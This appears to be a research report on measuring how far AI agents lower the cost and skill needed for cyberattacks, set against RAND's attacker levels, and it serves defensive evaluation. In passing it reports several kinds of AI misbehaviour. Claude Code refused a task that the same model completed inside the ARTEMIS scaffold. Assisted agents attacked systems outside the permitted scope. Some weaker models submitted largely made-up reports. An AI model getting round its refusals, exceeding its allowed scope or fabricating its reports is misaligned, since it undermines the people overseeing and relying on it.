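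The other reason is that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. METR found that GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. More copies would help only with the mixed third.

### How far the human times can be wrong

Every time horizon depends on estimates of how long tasks take humans, and these estimates are rough. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* estimated that The Last Ones would take a human 14 hours. AISI later estimated 20 hours for the same attack, which is 43% higher. If all AISI's task times were off by that much, its horizons would be off by the same proportion, equivalent to about two and a half months of progress at a doubling time of 4.7 months.

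Times for individual tasks can be off by much more. According to METR's analysis, 80% of single timings fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of estimates made without timing fall within a factor of four. A factor of four is two doublings, or more than nine months of progress at AISI's February rate. The longest tasks rely most on estimates, and METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports human timings for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

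If every human completion time were overestimated by the same factor, the horizons would also be too long, but their doubling time would not change. The published trends are therefore more trustworthy than the horizons, but comparisons with RAND's levels depend on the horizons.

Random errors in task-length estimates make the best models' 50% horizons too long, because the tasks with the longest estimates are more likely to have been overestimated. METR's rough correction lowers Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to 7 hours and 38 minutes, though METR stresses that this figure is very uncertain. False successes also inflate horizons. Metavert cites a METR finding that reviewers rejected at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours.

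The choice of tasks can matter as much. When METR revised its task set, GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, mostly because of the new tasks and chance. Opus 4.6's horizon falls to just over 7 hours if only METR's private tasks count. METR considers the mix of tasks the largest source of uncertainty, ahead of the choice of curve.

These errors matter more between OC1 and OC2 than between OC2 and OC3. Labour at OC2 is only five times that at OC1, so a fourfold error can make the two levels hard to tell apart. If the 20-hour estimate for The Last Ones were off by up to that factor, the true figure could be anywhere from 5 to 80 hours, and 80 hours is more than RAND's amateur has. From OC2 to OC3, total labour rises about fortyfold, far more than any likely timing error. Evaluators are more likely to misjudge that difference by counting thousands of short tasks as one long operation.

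## Converting performance into attack budgets

RAND gives every level a budget as well as a head count, so an evaluator can place an AI attack on the scale by its cost, measured in one of two ways. The attack price is what the attacker pays to run the AI, including the people and equipment it needs. The human-equivalent cost is what the attacker would have paid people to do the work the AI did. With a capable model, the two can differ by a factor of a hundred or more, which is enough to change the level.

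### Cost per success

The price of one attempt understates what an attack costs if most attempts fail. Irregular therefore proposed measuring cost per success, which AISI defines as the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, an attacker needs 1/*p* attempts on average. Adding the human side gives

cost per success = (*c* + *h*) / *p* + *F*,

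where *c* is the cost of running the model for one attempt, *h* is the cost of supervising it, and *F* is the one-off cost of setting up servers and a scaffold.

GPT-6.2 Astra's runs on Zero Energy, AISI's hardened company network, had a median cost of $168. All twelve succeeded, so *p* is 1 and the model's share of the cost is about $168 per takeover. If the attacker also spends $300 on setup and pays someone $60 an hour for five hours of supervision, the total is 168 + 300 + 300 = $768, most of it for setup and supervision. If the true success rate were 78%, which is still consistent with twelve successes in twelve runs, the expected total would be (168 + 300)/0.78 + 300 = $900. An OC1 attacker would then have $100 left to pay for the initial foothold, which the range supplied.

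The $168 is a median, but cost per success depends on the mean, so a few very long runs would make the true figure higher. By Zorz's figures, both models cost $10 to $11 an hour, so the older model, GPT-6 Astra, probably cost more ($429) because it took almost three times as long.

Cost per success also depends on the token limit. AISI and Irregular found that on difficult tasks, this cost first falls and then rises as the limit increases. It is high at very low limits because hardly any attempt succeeds, and at very high limits because the attacker keeps paying for attempts in which the model has already made a fatal mistake.

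The token limit that uses the fewest tokens per success may not be the best one for an attacker. In AISI's example, a model succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million. If every attempt used its full limit, a success would take an average of 2/0.05 = 40 million tokens with short attempts and 50/0.30 ≈ 167 million with long ones. But the 5% may come entirely from easy tasks, in which case no number of short attempts would solve a hard one. Against a live target, twenty short attempts are also more likely to set off an alarm than three or four long ones.

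With a limit of 50 million tokens, AISI's runs cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. At $10 an attempt, even a model that succeeds only 5% of the time would cost $200 per success, which is well within an OC1 budget.

### AI agents and paid professionals on the same network

Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) compared AI and human labour directly in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*. They recruited ten penetration testers, whose job is to find weaknesses in clients' systems by attacking them. The target was a university's live computer science network, with about 8,000 machines on 12 subnets. Each tester got an account with a student's permissions, a flat fee of $2,000 and about ten hours.

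The researchers also ran several AI agents, including their own, ARTEMIS. In ARTEMIS, a supervising model assigns work to subagents, and a separate module checks findings before submission. One version used GPT-5 throughout, while the other used a mixture of supervising models, with Claude Sonnet 4 for the subagents. The researchers scored each valid finding for technical difficulty and potential harm.

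| | ARTEMIS with GPT-5 | ARTEMIS with mixed models | Ten professionals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per hour | $18.21 | $59 | About $60 |
| Findings submitted | 11 | 11 | 71 in total |
| Valid findings | 6 | 9 | 69 in total, 3 to 13 each |
| Overall score | 53.2 | 95.2 | 25.4 to 111.4 |
| Cost per valid finding | $30 | $66 | $87 |

The mixed version came second overall, beating nine of the ten professionals, and the GPT-5 version beat five. The $60 is based on the average US penetration tester's salary of $125,034 and excludes an employer's other costs and a consultant's profit.

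The last row applies the cost-per-success formula to ten hours of work, without setup or supervision. The two ARTEMIS runs lasted 16 hours and cost $291.47 and $944.07, but Lin and colleagues scored only the first ten hours. Dividing the full cost by the valid findings would give $49 and $105.

Including the cost of supervision can make ARTEMIS more expensive than the professionals instead of cheaper. ARTEMIS submitted more false findings than people did, and in one case it mistook a redirect to the login page for a successful login. If a professional spent an hour checking each of its 11 submissions, at a total of $660, both versions would cost about $140 per valid finding. That is more than the professionals cost, and their submissions were nearly all valid. An attacker can check a finding by trying it, but a failed attempt may alert the defenders.

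People and agents also missed different flaws. Eight of the ten professionals found a way to take over a Windows machine through a graphical web page, but ARTEMIS missed it because the agent worked only with text commands. ARTEMIS broke into an old server that the professionals gave up on when their browsers would not open it. When the researchers gave ARTEMIS hints about four flaws it had missed, it found each of them at least once. An attacker could therefore gain much more from a little human guidance than the guidance costs.

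The same model was much more useful in some scaffolds than in others. GPT-5 outscored only two professionals in OpenAI's Codex and none in CyAgent. Claude Code refused the task, but the same underlying model did not refuse when it ran in ARTEMIS. Lin and colleagues released ARTEMIS as open source, so an attacker could copy it and save most of the setup cost.

The study had no realistic defence, because IT staff knew about the test and approved suspicious actions that they would normally have blocked. Ten hours is also short, since most penetration tests take one to two weeks. The models date from 2025, so the comparison is weak evidence of how today's agents would rank.

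### Pricing the work as human labour

To calculate a human-equivalent cost, an evaluator multiplies the hours that skilled people would need by an hourly rate. The choice of rate can change the result fourfold. Lin and colleagues used $60 an hour, which reflects an ordinary salary, whereas *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) used $500,000 a year for a security expert at Google, or $250 an hour over a 2,000-hour year.

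RAND's own levels offer a way to choose between them. The table prices the person-hours estimated earlier for each level at both rates.

| Level | Person-hours | At $60 an hour | At $250 an hour | RAND's budget limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | 24–48 | $1,440–2,880 | $6,000–12,000 | $1,000 |
| OC2 | 120–240 | $7,200–14,400 | $30,000–60,000 | $10,000 |
| OC3 | 5,000–10,000 | $300,000–600,000 | $1.25–2.5 million | $1 million |
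| OC4 | 200,000 | $12 million | $50 million | $10 million |
| OC5 | 4–10 million | $240–600 million | $1–2.5 billion | $1 billion |

At $60 an hour, the labour RAND describes for each level costs within a factor of about four of that level's budget limit. At $250 an hour, it would reach or exceed the limit at every level, and the single professional at OC2 would count as OC3. The $60 rate is therefore better for comparisons with RAND's limits, assuming the budgets are meant to cover wages at all.

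The Last Ones would take an expert about 20 hours, so its human-equivalent cost at this rate is $1,200. That is slightly above OC1's limit, so it falls at OC2. Zero Energy would exceed OC2's limit if it took more than 167 hours of human work, or about a month for one person.

### Which cost to compare with RAND's limits

Suppose Zero Energy would take three specialists a month, or about 500 hours. The human-equivalent cost would be $30,000, almost 180 times the $168 that the model cost. The takeover would be an OC3 operation by human-equivalent cost, even though its actual price is well within an OC1 budget.

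The $168 price alone ranks the operation too low, because RAND's limits describe what human teams spend, and $168 pays a professional for less than three hours. RAND also classifies an operation by the team it is comparable to, so the human-equivalent cost is the better guide to the scale of the technical work. The price is still needed to determine who can afford the attack. Together, the two figures support the limited uplift claim that an attacker with an OC1 budget can buy technical work that used to require an OC3 budget.

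This claim covers only work that money can buy, not an insider at the target or legal protection from a state. It also assumes that the attacker could have hired the specialists. Few professionals would commit a serious crime for their normal wage, so a model may remove a bigger obstacle than the $30,000 alone.

For states, both costs can mislead because, as RAND (2024) points out, a state can reuse its tools. If developing a capability costs *K*, a state uses it in *m* operations, and each operation costs a further *v*, then

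cost per operation = *K* / *m* + *v*.

In RAND's example, a Chrome exploit costs $500,000. A state that uses it in 100 operations and spends another $1,000 on each pays $6,000 per operation. That is within OC2's limit, although no OC2 attacker could have paid for the exploit. Once the state owns the exploit, the next operation costs only $1,000.

The institutions behind such operations cost far more than the operations themselves. RAND cites an estimate that North Korea spends $400 million to $800 million on cyber operations, at least forty times the limit for a single OC4 operation. An evaluator who counts only the cost of one more attack would leave out nearly all of this spending.

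Zhang avoids part of the problem by recording separately what an attacker already controls and what they could still buy. Zhang puts the cost of the Conti group's ransomware campaigns at $1 million to $10 million, above RAND's limit for OC3 ("cybercrime syndicates"). But a campaign can include many operations, so an evaluator should compare the cost per operation with RAND's limits.

### Which stage of an attack gets cheaper

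A model may make one part of an attack almost free and leave the rest as expensive as before. Rodriguez and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, built their framework around this problem. They divide an attack into seven stages and look for those where AI would lower the attacker's costs most. Their method has four steps:

1. Choose a set of typical attacks, much as statisticians choose a basket of goods to measure inflation. The team analysed more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks and settled on seven types, including phishing and zero-day attacks.
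2. Find the bottlenecks, which are the stages that cost attackers most in time, skill or money.
3. Test a model on those bottlenecks. The measures include how long it takes, how often it succeeds, how much skill its user needs and how easily it can repeat the work on other targets.
4. Combine the results into a score for how much the model lowers the cost of attacks.

To check the bottlenecks, ten of Google's offensive security experts considered 13 famous attacks, including Stuxnet, WannaCry and SolarWinds. They estimated how many days of work a Google security expert of median skill would need to repeat each stage without AI. The researchers converted the days to dollars at the $500,000 salary and called a stage a bottleneck if it made up at least 10% of an attack's total cost.

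| Stage | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck | Average share of cost | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | 7 | 19.2% | $44,800 |
| Weaponisation (preparing malware or exploits) | 9 | 35.9% | $206,700 |
| Delivery | 4 | 8.3% | $15,800 |
| Exploitation | 4 | 9.8% | $19,300 |
| Installation | 2 | 3.2% | $8,300 |
| Command and control (directing the infected machines) | 3 | 6.4% | $17,300 |
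| Actions on objectives (such as stealing data) | 5 | 17.6% | $525,000 |

SolarWinds accounts for most of the last figure, which falls to $16,500 without it.

These shares limit how much AI can save by improving a single stage. If a stage makes up a share *s* of the total and AI makes it *k* times cheaper, the attack costs

1 − *s* + *s* / *k*

of what it did before. Making weaponisation ten times cheaper lowers the total to 68%, and making it free lowers it to 64%. Even if weaponisation, reconnaissance and actions on objectives were all free, 27% of the cost would remain. RAND's budget limits are at least ten times apart, so AI has to make nearly every stage cheaper before a typical attack moves from one level's limit to the next.

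The shares are averages, however, and individual attacks can differ greatly from them. Only one or two experts initially estimated each case. The experts had detailed descriptions of what the attackers had done, so their estimates probably leave out much of the time the attackers spent on ideas that failed.

The model scores in the paper are out of date. Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 11 of 50 challenges, with a limit of 30 commands on each. It succeeded on 40% of the tasks about staying hidden and only 6% of those about exploiting flaws. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra was doing far better on exploitation than on evasion in Irregular's tests. The tests differ, so the results aren't directly comparable, but the stages where AI saves attackers the most have probably changed. An evaluator can still use the cost shares as a rough guide and replace the model scores with current ones.

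### How soon a dollar figure expires

The price of running AI falls so quickly that a cost estimate can be badly out of date within a year. The cost of a given level of performance has fallen by an estimated 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year, according to *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), a report by the research group Epoch AI. The estimate tracks the cheapest way to reach a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games (Roodman and Bye, 2026, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*).

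Single cases can be more extreme. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 cost about 30 cents a question when it scored 75% on a test of PhD-level science. *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (Tabarrok, 2026) puts the cost of roughly the same score in mid-2026 at $0.0004 a question, a 725-fold fall in under 18 months.

None of the five benchmarks tests hacking, and the rate at which costs fall varies widely even within mathematics. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites estimates that the cost per correct answer, a form of cost per success, fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics benchmark and 3.23-fold a year on another. The table applies these rates and Epoch AI's to the cost of an attack.

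| Fall in price per year | Cost of a $168 run after one year | Time for a tenfold fall | Time for a hundredfold fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.23-fold | $52 | 24 months | 47 months |
| 13-fold | $13 | 11 months | 22 months |
| 24.5-fold | $7 | 9 months | 17 months |

An attack at OC2's budget limit comes within OC1's if its cost falls tenfold, and one at OC3's limit comes within OC2's if its cost falls a hundredfold. At Epoch AI's rate of decline, an attack that needs $10,000 of computing today would need $1,000 in 11 months.

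Zero Energy reports one comparison from hacking itself, in which the median cost fell 61% from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI released the two models no more than three and a half months apart. The decline was faster than Epoch AI's average, though one pair of models isn't enough to establish a trend.

Cheaper AI lowers only the model's part of the bill. In the earlier example, the attacker paid $168 for the model and $600 for setup and supervision. If the model's price fell 13-fold, the total would fall only from $768 to $613. After that, attacks would become much cheaper only if models needed less supervision or attackers could spread the setup cost over more targets.

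Human-equivalent costs also go out of date, because specialists will use models too. Once a model can do $30,000 of specialist work for $168, hiring specialists to do that work will no longer cost $30,000. Evaluators comparing results with RAND's 2024 limits should therefore price the labour as if people worked without AI, as Google's experts did, and record the date and hourly rate with the result.

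## Measuring how far AI lifts people of known skill

The uplift claim is that an attacker with a model can do what used to take an attacker one level higher. Tests of a model working alone can't confirm or refute this, because a person and a model together may do worse or better than the model by itself. A beginner may ask the wrong question, mistype a command or give up, while a professional may notice that the model is stuck and redirect it.

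### RAND's trial with the chatbots of 2025

RAND ran an uplift study for AISI between September 2025 and January 2026. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest et al., 2026) describes the study, a randomised controlled trial with 157 people. The researchers wanted to study attackers less skilled than expert hackers, so they recruited novices and "technical" participants, some of whom had a background in cybersecurity. Half of the participants could use AI, and the other half, in the control groups, could not.

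The participants had eight hours to work through three complete attack chains, which covered network operations, breaking into operating systems, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Those with AI used leading models from August 2025 or earlier as chatbots: OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. A chatbot could suggest a command, but the participant had to run it and report what happened.

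| Effect of AI access | Novices | Technical participants |
|---|---|---|
| Completion of the easiest chain | Up 18 percentage points | Up 5 percentage points |
| Speed of those who completed a challenge | 2.2 times faster | 1.4 times faster |
| Completion of the harder chains | Almost nobody finished, with or without AI | Almost nobody finished, with or without AI |

The gains in completion were generally not statistically significant, so chance could explain them. Suppose, for example, that half the participants were novices, which puts about 39 in each group, and that 30% of those without AI finished the easiest chain, compared with 48% of those with it. The 95% confidence interval (the range of true gains that fit the result) would then run from about −3 to 39 points, so AI might have had no effect or might have more than doubled the completion rate. RAND would have needed about 110 novices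 in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 18 points. The trial is therefore weak evidence that chatbots didn't help, and even weaker evidence that they helped novices more than technical people.

The result on the harder chains is firmer. Whatever help the chatbots gave, it hardly ever got anyone to the end.

The speed figures warrant more caution because they cover only people who finished. If some weaker participants finished only because they had AI, the finishers with AI were not comparable to those without it.

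Novices gained most on the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, meaning that AI gave people some basic skills, the motivation to carry on, or both. On RAND's scale, this would mean more people attempting OC1 operations, with little change in what each can achieve. Criminals who are already motivated might get less of this uplift than paid volunteers.

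Refusals also held participants back. Half of those with AI had a request refused, and 40% of those refused needed three or more follow-ups. Someone with an unrestricted copy of the same model might have gained more.

### Smaller studies of assistance

Two smaller studies found clearer gains on narrower work. Che, Poveda and colleagues, in *Script Kiddie Uplift*, gave 38 novices eight small attack tasks, divided into steps. In some attempts the novices had code written by mid-2025 models, and in others they had only the internet. Over 101 attempts, novices with the code got 0.88 steps further on average, with a confidence interval of 0.16 to 1.71. A second analysis, which compared the effects task by task, also found a gain, but it was not statistically significant.

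Among people who tried both conditions, those below the 60th percentile closed 47% of the gap to the top performers. This figure may overstate how much they gained, because people picked out for doing badly on one task tend to do better on the next anyway.

In *Decompiling the Synergy*, Basque, Doria and colleagues (2026) came closest to testing whether AI lifts people from one skill level to the next. They asked 24 novices and 24 experts to reverse engineer two programs and explain how to obtain a hidden flag. Each participant had an AI assistant for one randomly chosen program. The default model was GPT-4o, according to *Potential and Challenges of Large Language Models for Reverse Engineering* (2025).

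With the assistant, the novices' comprehension rate (understanding gained per unit of time) rose by about 98% and matched the experts' rate. The experts gained little, and false suggestions about vulnerabilities sometimes set them back. Participants could not run the programs, so the result covers only reading code. They also rated their own expertise.

Other evidence suggests that experienced people gain more from AI. Hack The Box, a company that runs hacking exercises, compared 120 teams using AI agents with 958 human-only teams in a three-day competition. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports large productivity gains for experienced teams and weaker results for less skilled ones. The teams were competition entrants, so they may have differed in more than their use of AI. Digital Watch's *Cybercrime communities face skills gap despite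 rise of AI tools* describes a similar pattern among criminals, based on more than 100 million posts on underground forums.

Task difficulty could explain much of the disagreement. On easy tasks, experts have little room to improve, so novices show the larger gain. On hard tasks, novices may fail even with help, while experts can use the same help to succeed.

### The same challenges with an agent

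RAND soon repeated its challenges without the participants. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of Claude Code, Anthropic's software that lets a model run commands on a computer, with Sonnet and Opus 4.6. Claude Code solved every challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. These included the challenges that neither novices nor technical users had solved in eight hours.

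The researchers' prompts contained no meaningful security knowledge, and they stepped in only when a process stopped responding. They conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code could do the same.

That conclusion is plausible, but no novices took part in the second study. RAND's researchers knew that each challenge had a solution and could recognise a stalled process, and a beginner might lack both advantages. One model also used progress that another model had already made on the target, so not every success was independent. The second study measured what an agent can do with minimal supervision, and it is evidence of uplift only when combined with the human failures in the first study.

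### Whether the model or the agent made the difference

Two things changed between RAND's studies, and the two combinations that would separate them are missing.

| | Models of 2025 | Models of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot used by a person | Almost nobody finished the harder chains | Not tested |
| Agent that runs its own commands | Not tested | Solved every challenge |

GPT-5 provides some evidence about the empty cell for 2025. It was one of RAND's chatbots, but as an agent in the ARTEMIS scaffold it outscored five of the ten professionals in the university network study by Lin and colleagues. The tasks were different, but this suggests that the chatbot format kept people from using some of what the 2025 models could do. An agent runs its own commands, whereas a person using a chatbot may mistype them or give up after repeated errors.

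A biology study indicates that newer models also give better advice. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans analysed conversations from a 2025 laboratory trial and found that the models had often given incorrect advice (*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*). Models from 2026 were more accurate. A person using a 2026 chatbot would probably have done better on RAND's challenges too, though nobody has measured by how much.

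The two changes probably depend on each other. *Humans vs. Machines* (Doria, De Rosa and colleagues, 2026) gave nine models the two programs from the reverse-engineering study, with tools for inspecting the code. For each program, it compared the models with the ten of the 48 participants who had understood that program fastest. GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3 scored within one point of these people on a seven-point scale and took about 11 minutes per program, while the people took 47 to 75.

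Weaker models got little from the same tools. In 12 of the 17 runs that scored zero, the model made at most two useful tool calls and then submitted a report it had largely made up. Gemma 4 31B averaged 3.2 points on one program when it had to fetch the code piece by piece, and 6.8 when the researchers put the entire reconstructed code into its prompt. The same change made no significant difference for the strongest models as a group. So the switch to agents probably helped in RAND's follow-up because the 2026 models were good enough to use the tools.

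### Professionals working with an agent

*Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested people who already knew how to attack a network. The researchers paired 40 penetration testers by experience and gave one randomly chosen member of each pair Claude Code running DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Each tester had eight hours to attack an identical copy of a simulated company network. The network's public zone led to three internal zones, and testers knew only the entry address and which systems they were allowed to attack. The researchers also ran the agent once on its own.

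| | Testers without AI | Testers with the agent | Agent alone, one run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid findings | 5.6 on average | 15.3 on average | 22 |
| Score, weighted by severity | 26.75 on average | 65.95 on average | 76 |
| Got findings on internal systems | 3 of 20 | 13 of 20 | No |
| Attacked systems outside the permitted scope | 2 of 20 | 15 of 20 | Yes |

The share of testers who reached the internal network rose from 15% to 65%. Treating the pairs as two separate groups gives a confidence interval of roughly 24 to 76 percentage points for this gain, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Running the model cost about 5% of the testers' pay, or around $7.50 per tester.

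The agent alone found more flaws than the average assisted tester but never got beyond the public zone. It kept working on a web application that gave it no further access. One tester whose agent started on the same application told it to try a different one, and the agent then got into the internal network. Another tester's agent said it had run out of options, but the tester disagreed and the agent found a way in. A third tester accepted a similar conclusion and stopped.

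These cases show how a skilled person can add to an agent's work, but one run of the agent alone is weak evidence of how often it would fail. An agent with a 65% chance of getting inside would still fail about one run in three.

### Which step up the scale the results support

RAND's OC1 attacker has limited professional expertise in security, while the OC2 attacker is broadly capable. Most participants in these studies fit one of the two descriptions reasonably well.

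| Participants | Nearest level without AI | Gain with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Novices in the RAND and *Script Kiddie Uplift* studies | Bottom of OC1 | Small or uncertain |
| RAND's technical participants | OC1 | Small or uncertain |
| Novices in the reverse-engineering study | OC1 | Matched experts at understanding code |
| Penetration testers | Mostly OC2 | Far more likely to reach internal systems |

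Both of RAND's skill groups fall within OC1. Even if novices with chatbots had caught up completely with technical people, they would only have moved from the bottom of OC1 to nearer the top. To test whether AI could lift people to OC2, RAND would have needed experienced professionals to attempt the same challenges without AI.

There is therefore no good evidence that the 2025 chatbots raised attackers from OC1 to OC2 in whole attacks. The evidence is much stronger for the 2026 agents, which solved challenges that people at OC1 could not. If a broadly capable professional could solve those challenges, an OC1 attacker with an agent can now do some of the technical work of OC2. But eight hours is only a sixth to a third of the time assumed earlier for an OC1 operation, so with more time a few persistent amateurs might have succeeded without an agent.

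The penetration testers' results bear on the step from OC2 to OC3, which has ten people. If ten unassisted testers worked separately, each with a 15% chance of getting inside, at least one would succeed

1 − 0.85^10 ≈ 80%

of the time. One tester with the agent succeeded 65% of the time, which is close to ten people's chances but still below them. The comparison is very rough, because three successes in 20 fit a true rate anywhere from about 3% to 38%, which would give the ten testers a 28% to 99% chance. A real OC3 team would also share its discoveries and have months to use them. The study supports a large gain at OC2 without establishing a step to OC3.

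### What eight-hour studies leave out

None of the studies followed a group working together for months. AI could help more in a long operation, for example by keeping track of thousands of machines, or it could help less if its mistakes accumulated. The penetration testers' agents sometimes left earlier findings out of their reports, and reviewers rejected 25.5% of the findings that assisted testers submitted. An attacker who relied on such records for months could waste a lot of time.

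There is also little evidence about the best hackers. Only three testers in each of Yu and colleagues' groups had extensive experience. The highest score in the study was 158, from a tester working without AI, while the best AI-assisted tester scored 135. These scores don't measure how much an agent would help the specialists in an OC4 operation, who may be looking for kinds of flaws that nobody has described.

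RAND's challenges all had known solutions. The penetration testers had to choose their own routes, but in an exercise network that offered ways in.

Participants didn't face live defenders either. Sperisen and colleagues recommend adding them to future tests, and note that AI may also be helping defenders. The out-of-scope attacks, 505 by assisted testers and 8 by unassisted testers, suggest why this matters. Criminals aren't bound by a permitted scope, but an agent that probes every machine it finds gives a security team more chances to notice it.

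Trials with people also go out of date quickly. RAND published its chatbot trial on 28 May 2026 and the agent results less than a month later. Researchers can update their findings cheaply by repeating old challenges with new agents, provided they still have results from unassisted people for comparison.

### When access matters more than skill

An agent that does all the work makes its user's skill irrelevant. Let *S*(*x*) be the chance that a person of skill *x* succeeds without AI, and *q* the chance that the agent succeeds alone. If the person adds nothing, then

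uplift = *q* − *S*(*x*).

Suppose *q* is 90%. With the agent, a novice who would otherwise succeed 2% of the time gains 88 percentage points, and a professional who would otherwise succeed 60% of the time gains 30, but both end up at 90%. The size of the uplift then mostly reflects how weak the person was without the agent. An estimate of how many people can get the agent is more useful to a defender.

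If *N* would-be attackers each make one attempt and a share *a* of them have access, the expected number of successes is *N* × *a* × *q*. With 1,000 amateurs, 2% access and the same agent (*q* = 90%), that is 18 successes. If access rises to 40%, the expected number is 360, although neither the agent nor anyone's skill has improved.

Access depends on price, safeguards and the ability to install the software. Using AI on all of RAND's challenges cost under $20, so price is no obstacle at OC1. Safeguards on a company's own service can be an obstacle, but anyone can download GLM-5.2 instead. On AISI's narrow tasks, GLM-5.2 roughly matches Opus 4.6, one of the models in RAND's follow-up. Installation still deters some people, though chatbots can help with that too.

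Skill still matters where the agent falls short alone, as it did in the penetration testers' network. It can also matter after a break-in. Fadilpašić (2026), in *A newbie hacker used "vague, low-skill prompts" in Claude and Codex*, reports that a beginner whose agents breached 14 companies left large gaps in his own work. But fewer and fewer tasks need a skilled user. GPT-6.2 Astra needed no guidance in Zero Energy, so an amateur with unrestricted access might do as well as a professional in that part of an attack.

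## Modelling attack success at each level from benchmark scores

The harm done by attackers with AI depends on how many there are, how often they attack, how often they succeed and how much each success costs the victim. Uplift studies mostly measure success. GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* says that few published risk models explain how AI capabilities turn into harm, and builds one for data-destroying worms. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) lists frameworks that connect capabilities to harm among the field's priorities.

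SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, published nine such models in December 2025. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) uses benchmark scores to estimate expected losses in dollars, and defines the attacker in each model by RAND's operational capacity levels.

### Six steps from a score to a loss

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), a companion paper, sets out the method in general form. For cyberattacks, the steps are:

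1. Choose attack scenarios, each with an attacker level, a target and a type of attack.
2. Build a risk model of each scenario from four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage per success.
3. Estimate the factors for a baseline world in which AI gives attackers little or no help.
4. Choose indicators of AI capability, in this case scores on two hacking benchmarks.
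5. Ask experts what each factor would be if attackers had an AI model with a given score.
6. Combine the estimates and their uncertainty into a range for the yearly loss.

If *N* is the number of attackers, *A* the attempts per attacker, *P* the chance of success and *D* the damage, then

expected yearly loss = *N* × *A* × *P* × *D*.

The nine scenarios cover all five levels.

| Level | Target | Attack |
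|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Small or medium-sized organisation with money to steal | Phishing, then redirecting the payment of a genuine invoice |
| OC2 | Organisation with sensitive data, such as a healthcare provider | Data theft with purchased logins, then extortion |
| OC2 | Small or medium-sized company | Phishing for logins to sell to other criminals |
| OC3 | Bank, retailer or telecoms company | Flooding a service with traffic until it fails |
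| OC3 | Company with 75–250 employees | Ransomware, after entry through a flaw in a public-facing application |
| OC3 | Company with revenue of $250 million to $1 billion | The same |
| OC4 | Regional electricity distributor with about 500,000 customers | Sabotage of the power supply |
| OC4 | Multi-state electricity company with 7–9 million customers | The same |
| OC5 | Large defence and aerospace contractor | Espionage with malware that keeps rewriting itself |

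Murray and colleagues kept only scenarios in which they expected AI to make a noticeable difference, so the results don't show what share of all cyberattacks AI makes worse.

The choice of scenarios also limits what the results can show about RAND's levels. The two ransomware scenarios differ only in the target, as do the two sabotage scenarios, but no two scenarios differ only in the attacker. The models can therefore estimate how much more damage an OC2 group does with AI, but not whether AI raises it to the level of an OC3 group.

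### Multiplying the stages of an attack

To estimate *P*, Murray and colleagues divide each attack into stages taken from MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' behaviour. It has 14 "tactics", which are objectives such as getting into a network or stealing data. A scenario includes a tactic only if failing at it would make the whole attack fail. The chance of success is then the product

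*P* = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ,

where each *p* is the chance of completing a stage, given success at the one before. Some tactics can succeed in more than one way. If either of two independent techniques is enough and the attacker can try both, the chance is *p* + *q* − *pq*, so two techniques that each work half the time give 75%.

The ransomware attack on the smaller company has nine stages that can fail. The table gives the most likely value for each stage, first without AI, then with the best AI of October 2025, and then with an AI model that can solve the hardest benchmark tasks in the study. Murray and colleagues did not ask for new estimates for stages that already succeeded at least 85% of the time.

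| Stage | Without AI | AI of October 2025 | Hardest tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting into the network | 60% | 66% | 77% |
| Running malicious code | 50% | 61% | 60% |
| Gaining administrator rights | 70% | 76% | 82% |
| Finding valuable systems and data | 85% | Not re-estimated | Not re-estimated |
| Moving to other machines | 65% | 70% | 71% |
| Collecting data | 90% | Not re-estimated | Not re-estimated |
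| Keeping contact with the infected machines | 90% | Not re-estimated | Not re-estimated |
| Sending the data out | 85% | Not re-estimated | Not re-estimated |
| Encrypting files and disrupting the company | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Product of all nine | 6.4% | About 10% | About 13% |

The last two products keep the stages that were not re-estimated at their baseline values.

Even without AI, every stage succeeds at least half the time, but the whole attack succeeds only about once in 16 attempts. RAND's experts gave OC3 attackers a 60–80% chance of exploiting a flaw that already has a patch, which is consistent with the 60% for the first stage here. An attack vector can therefore have a high feasibility score even when the attacker is unlikely to complete the operation.

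The product also shows how much AI can help by improving only part of an attack. If AI raises the chance of running malicious code from 50% to 75%, the chance that the whole attack succeeds rises by the same factor of 1.5, from 6.4% to 9.6%. If AI also raises the chance of getting in from 60% to 90%, the overall chance reaches 14.4%. Making both stages certain would bring it to 21.3%, and nearly four in five attacks would still fail at the remaining stages.

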